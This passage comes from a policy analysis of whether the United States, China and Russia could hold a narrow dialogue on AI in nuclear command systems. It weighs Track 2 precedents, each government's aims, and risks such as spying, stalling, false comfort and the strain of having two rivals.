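Track 2 groups have helped to produce official nuclear texts before. The clearest example is the P5 glossary, which grew out of work by American and Chinese scientists. In an older example, American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings in the 1960s that missile defences would drive both sides to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when American leaders put it to him in 1967, but his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty five years later. Historians usually give the scientists some of the credit, although Soviet leaders also feared losing a race against American technology.

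There is less evidence about Track 2 talks on AI. AsiaOne says the work of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue "helps inform official discussions", but gives no example. In September 2026, two of its participants published proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings suggested that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, and Tianjiao Jiang proposed the military hotline mentioned earlier. About two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel. The timing is weak evidence that the proposals influenced them, because neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Lonergan reports that American officials suggested an incident-notification mechanism to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, shortly before the summit.

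The dialogue's influence on the Lima statement is also unproven. On the American side, the idea has another known source. A former White House official told ChinaTalk about proposing in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decision-making. Pentagon officials found the proposal "weird", and it entered the 2022 posture review almost by default because they had "bigger fish to fry". Unofficial talks may still have helped Chinese officials become comfortable with the principle, but no public document shows this.

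The Strategic Foresight Group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy have brought together experts from the P5 countries for roundtables in Geneva since 2022. The Centre's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), a summary of the December 2024 meeting, recommends that the P5 add AI terms to its glossary, give the subject to the experts' group attached to the official P5 process, and hold regular meetings of senior officers and diplomats. There is no public sign that the P5 has done any of these. The summary also says that neural networks should not be used in any military system, which no major power is likely to accept. The organisers note that participants disagreed on several points and that the summary is not a consensus document.

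The US State Department's arms-control bureau funded the confidential P5 discussions that Saltini organised. Saltini recommended that officials in bilateral talks concentrate on keeping human control, while unofficial experts work out practical ways to assure it. This division seems sensible, because unofficial experts can explore even bad ideas without committing anyone to them.

At the most recent meeting, in Beijing on 9 and 10 November 2026, former senior American officials met Chinese experts and former officials for a third round of talks on fail-safe reviews, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing*. They worked on principles for such reviews and compared views on how AI might add to nuclear risks. The participants attended in a personal capacity, and the organisers don't claim that either government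 has adopted the results.

### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow want

The United States wants to use AI widely in NC3. The former official interviewed by ChinaTalk called "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong, and said AI "has to be throughout" the system, with only the decision to use nuclear weapons reserved for the president. Washington could therefore repeat the Lima promise without giving anything up, but would closely examine any limit on AI in early warning.

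The administration also wants to stay ahead of China. In a November 2026 speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", while the two countries went on competing. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The administration is even less open to global rules. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, has said that the United States will seek limited nuclear options "that advantage us" in a regional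 war, Perry World House reports. A military that plans to fight and control a limited nuclear war will want fast and flexible command systems.

These positions leave room for hotlines, notices and statements of principle. American voters might accept somewhat more. In a YouGov poll that the Nuclear Threat Initiative helped commission, 85 per cent of registered voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks. However, the poll's sponsors favour such cooperation, and the question was too general to measure support for any particular limit.

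Much of China's caution comes from having a far smaller arsenal than the United States or Russia. Beijing has long argued that those two countries should make deep cuts before it joins talks on weapon numbers. It also relies on secrecy to protect its forces, since an enemy would have fewer weapons and command links to find and destroy. Chinese officials will therefore probably be more willing to discuss principles than the details of how warnings and orders are sent.

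Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In theory, it therefore has less need for fast decisions and can more easily promise human control. But China is also building early-warning systems that could let it launch before an enemy's warheads arrive. If a false alarm led it to launch, it would use nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating. Its no-first-use policy therefore gives it a strong reason to care whether AI makes warnings more or less reliable. China may also try to turn the dialogue towards a no-first-use treaty, which it proposed to the other P5 states in 2024. The United States would resist, because it keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend its allies.

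China, like the United States, wants to keep the benefits of AI. Mennesson and Harjani report that China abstained on the UN resolution for reasons similar to those of the states that complained the resolution neglected AI's benefits. Lonergan notes that China's current economic plan aims for leadership in science and technology, and that China also considers AI a possible danger to Communist Party rule. China also argues that safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, presumably meaning American controls on chip exports.

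In its June 2026 paper, Russia calls it premature to begin discussing "restrictions and prohibitions" before states agree on a basic vocabulary, but it does not object to a dialogue on military AI. Its position is an argument for starting with the first agenda item. Russia also insists that each state choose its own forms of human control and that any exchange of information be voluntary. It prefers to hold the wider debate in the UN Disarmament Commission and the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons. Both work by consensus, so Russia could block any result it disliked.

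Russia does support some international texts on AI. In November 2026 a UN committee adopted a Russian draft resolution on governing AI, which excludes military uses, by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions (Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026)). Russia seems to want international principles for commercial AI, where American and Chinese companies lead, but as few as possible for its own weapons.

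A ban on attacking NC3 might appeal to Russia more than the rest of the agenda, because Ukrainian drones have hit Russian warning radars and communications centres. Since the ban wouldn't bind Ukraine, Russia would probably demand that the United States stop helping with such attacks, and might ask for much wider limits on American support for Ukraine.

### Why leave out arsenals, chips and AI development?

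A limited dialogue would exclude nuclear arsenals, chips and general limits on AI development because each involves a dispute that could block progress on everything else. The United States wants China to accept limits on its arsenal, China wants the two larger nuclear powers to cut theirs first, and Russia wants British and French weapons to count. China also wants access to chip technology that the United States withholds partly to slow China's military progress. General limits on AI development would affect the whole economy, and both the United States and China are trying to win the competition in AI. Lonergan points out that the present US-Chinese talks would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power, which makes them easier to accept.

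Perry World House suggests that there may be more potential for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than in other parts of either field. Nuclear arms control has stalled, and the old model of two superpowers may not work with three major nuclear powers, but concern about AI has created diplomatic momentum that nuclear negotiators could use. It also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because companies have published many of their standards and testing practices, and an agreement could refer to those without exposing a classified programme.

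The evidence for this argument is mixed. Dialogue on AI in nuclear command has made more progress than dialogue on nuclear weapons alone. Biden and Xi agreed on the Lima sentence while China was refusing arms-control consultations, and no state has accepted a new limit on its arsenal since New START expired. But it has made less progress than dialogue on AI alone. In 2025 the UN's general resolution on military AI won far more support than the nuclear one, and the US-Chinese dialogue and incident channel of 2026 also concern AI in general. Adding nuclear weapons to an AI agreement may therefore make it harder to reach, though a text written by the nuclear-armed states themselves would probably do better than one written by Mexico.

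Mennesson and Harjani were more pessimistic in 2025. They thought it was unrealistic to expect the United States and China to limit AI in NC3, and they considered further steps after Lima unlikely in the short term. The two governments did take further steps within a year, but none of those steps limits AI in NC3. Narrow talks have so far produced channels and principles, but nobody yet knows whether they can produce restrictions.

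A narrow agenda also leaves out some causes of the danger. Kimball argues that AI and the risk of nuclear war "can no longer be understood or governed in isolation". Plans for prompt retaliation, for instance, limit the time for checking an AI warning. Negotiators could address this without discussing the size of arsenals, for example by asking how each state confirms a warning and whether its leader has to decide before the confirmation arrives.

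### Spying and stalling

A government could attend the talks mainly to learn about its rival's command system. Delegations can manage this risk by deciding in advance what they will disclose and by asking about promises, vocabulary and message formats, which reveals much less than asking about equipment. Both sides would also learn something. The United States publishes far more about its nuclear command than China or Russia does, so American officials could learn more from even modest Chinese or Russian answers than they gave away.

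Talks can also inform a government's own civilians. In the strategic arms talks that began in 1969, the Americans used their own intelligence to describe Soviet weapons. According to a well-known account, General Nikolai Ogarkov of the Soviet delegation asked them not to discuss such details in front of Soviet civilians. If civilian officials in today's nuclear-armed states are similarly uninformed about how their armed forces use AI, preparing for a dialogue would give them a reason to ask.

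Critics may also suspect that China or Russia would use talks to gain time. This worry has a good precedent in the negotiations between NATO and the Warsaw Pact over conventional forces in central Europe, which ran from 1973 to 1989 without reaching an agreement. Both the Soviet Union and the United States used those talks to stall. The Nixon administration supported them partly because they gave it an argument against senators who wanted to bring American troops home.

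Delay does the most harm when one side holds back while it waits. The United States and its rivals could keep modernising their forces during a limited dialogue, so they would lose little beyond officials' time if it stalled. Each side would also learn fairly quickly whether the other was serious if they set a deadline for a small result, such as a tested incident message within a year.

### Would a small agreement replace a larger one?

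Governments might cite a promise about AI as proof that they were reducing nuclear danger while they expanded their arsenals. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water had a somewhat similar effect. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and much of the public lost interest in nuclear testing. The United States and the Soviet Union then moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

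Other small agreements did not prevent larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1971 accidents agreement during their talks on strategic weapons, and signed it eight months before they signed limits on missiles and missile defences, though the small agreement didn't necessarily lead to the larger ones. In 2026 there are also no arms reduction negotiations that a promise about AI could displace.

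False comfort is harder to rule out. A leader who believed a rival had made its command system safe might take more risks in a crisis, and the public might hear "humans will stay in control" and assume a false alarm could no longer start a war. Kimball calls the principle "necessary" but "insufficient". A joint statement could reduce this misunderstanding by listing what it doesn't cover, such as AI in early warning or launch on warning, although governments rarely like to publicize gaps in their agreements.

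### Taiwan, sanctions and export controls

A government can still end talks because of a dispute that was left off the agenda. China suspended arms-control consultations in 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In August 2022, it had cut several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, and it agreed to restore them only in November 2023. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter similarly asked the Senate in January 1980 to postpone its vote on the second strategic arms treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

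Governments sometimes keep talking when they want the result enough. In May 1972 the United States mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and Soviet leaders still received Richard Nixon in Moscow two weeks later to sign the treaty limiting missile defences. The two presidents also agreed on the Lima sentence themselves while the consultations were suspended.

Routine technical measures also tend to outlast political talks. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, Russia said it would continue to notify the United States of missile launches under the 1988 agreement. This suggests agreeing on message formats and assigning duty officers early, so that notifications could continue if either side cancelled the next meeting. China, however, has left hotlines unanswered during crises. Governments might be less tempted to cut off a channel that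 officers used every week for routine notices, but the United States and China have not tried this with each other on AI.

### Two rivals at once

Restraint towards one rival can weaken a state against another. The United States left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, mainly over alleged Russian cheating, but American officials also complained that China was free to build the same missiles. Warhead limits raise the same problem. If Russia cut its stockpile to the American level of 3,700, the United States would still face about 4,300 Russian and Chinese warheads combined, and China could keep adding more. American planners who worry about fighting both at once would consider equal numbers with Russia a disadvantage.

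A state can promise one rival that humans will control nuclear launches without necessarily weakening its position against another. If the United States promised Russia that no machine would order a launch, it would lose nothing against China unless it wanted such a machine for use against China. Definitions and incident notices are similar. A ban on attacking NC3 would restrict a state more, but if it applied only between its parties, the United States could accept one with either Russia or China and keep its options against the other.

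Even so, two separate bilateral dialogues would have gaps. Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China to build a missile-warning system, so American officials would have to assume that anything they told one country about warning might reach the other. And if an AI agent disrupted an American warning network, a denial from China would leave Russia as a suspect, so the United States would need to ask both within minutes. It could do this over two links, but it would help if all three countries had agreed beforehand on a message format and the meaning of each term in it.
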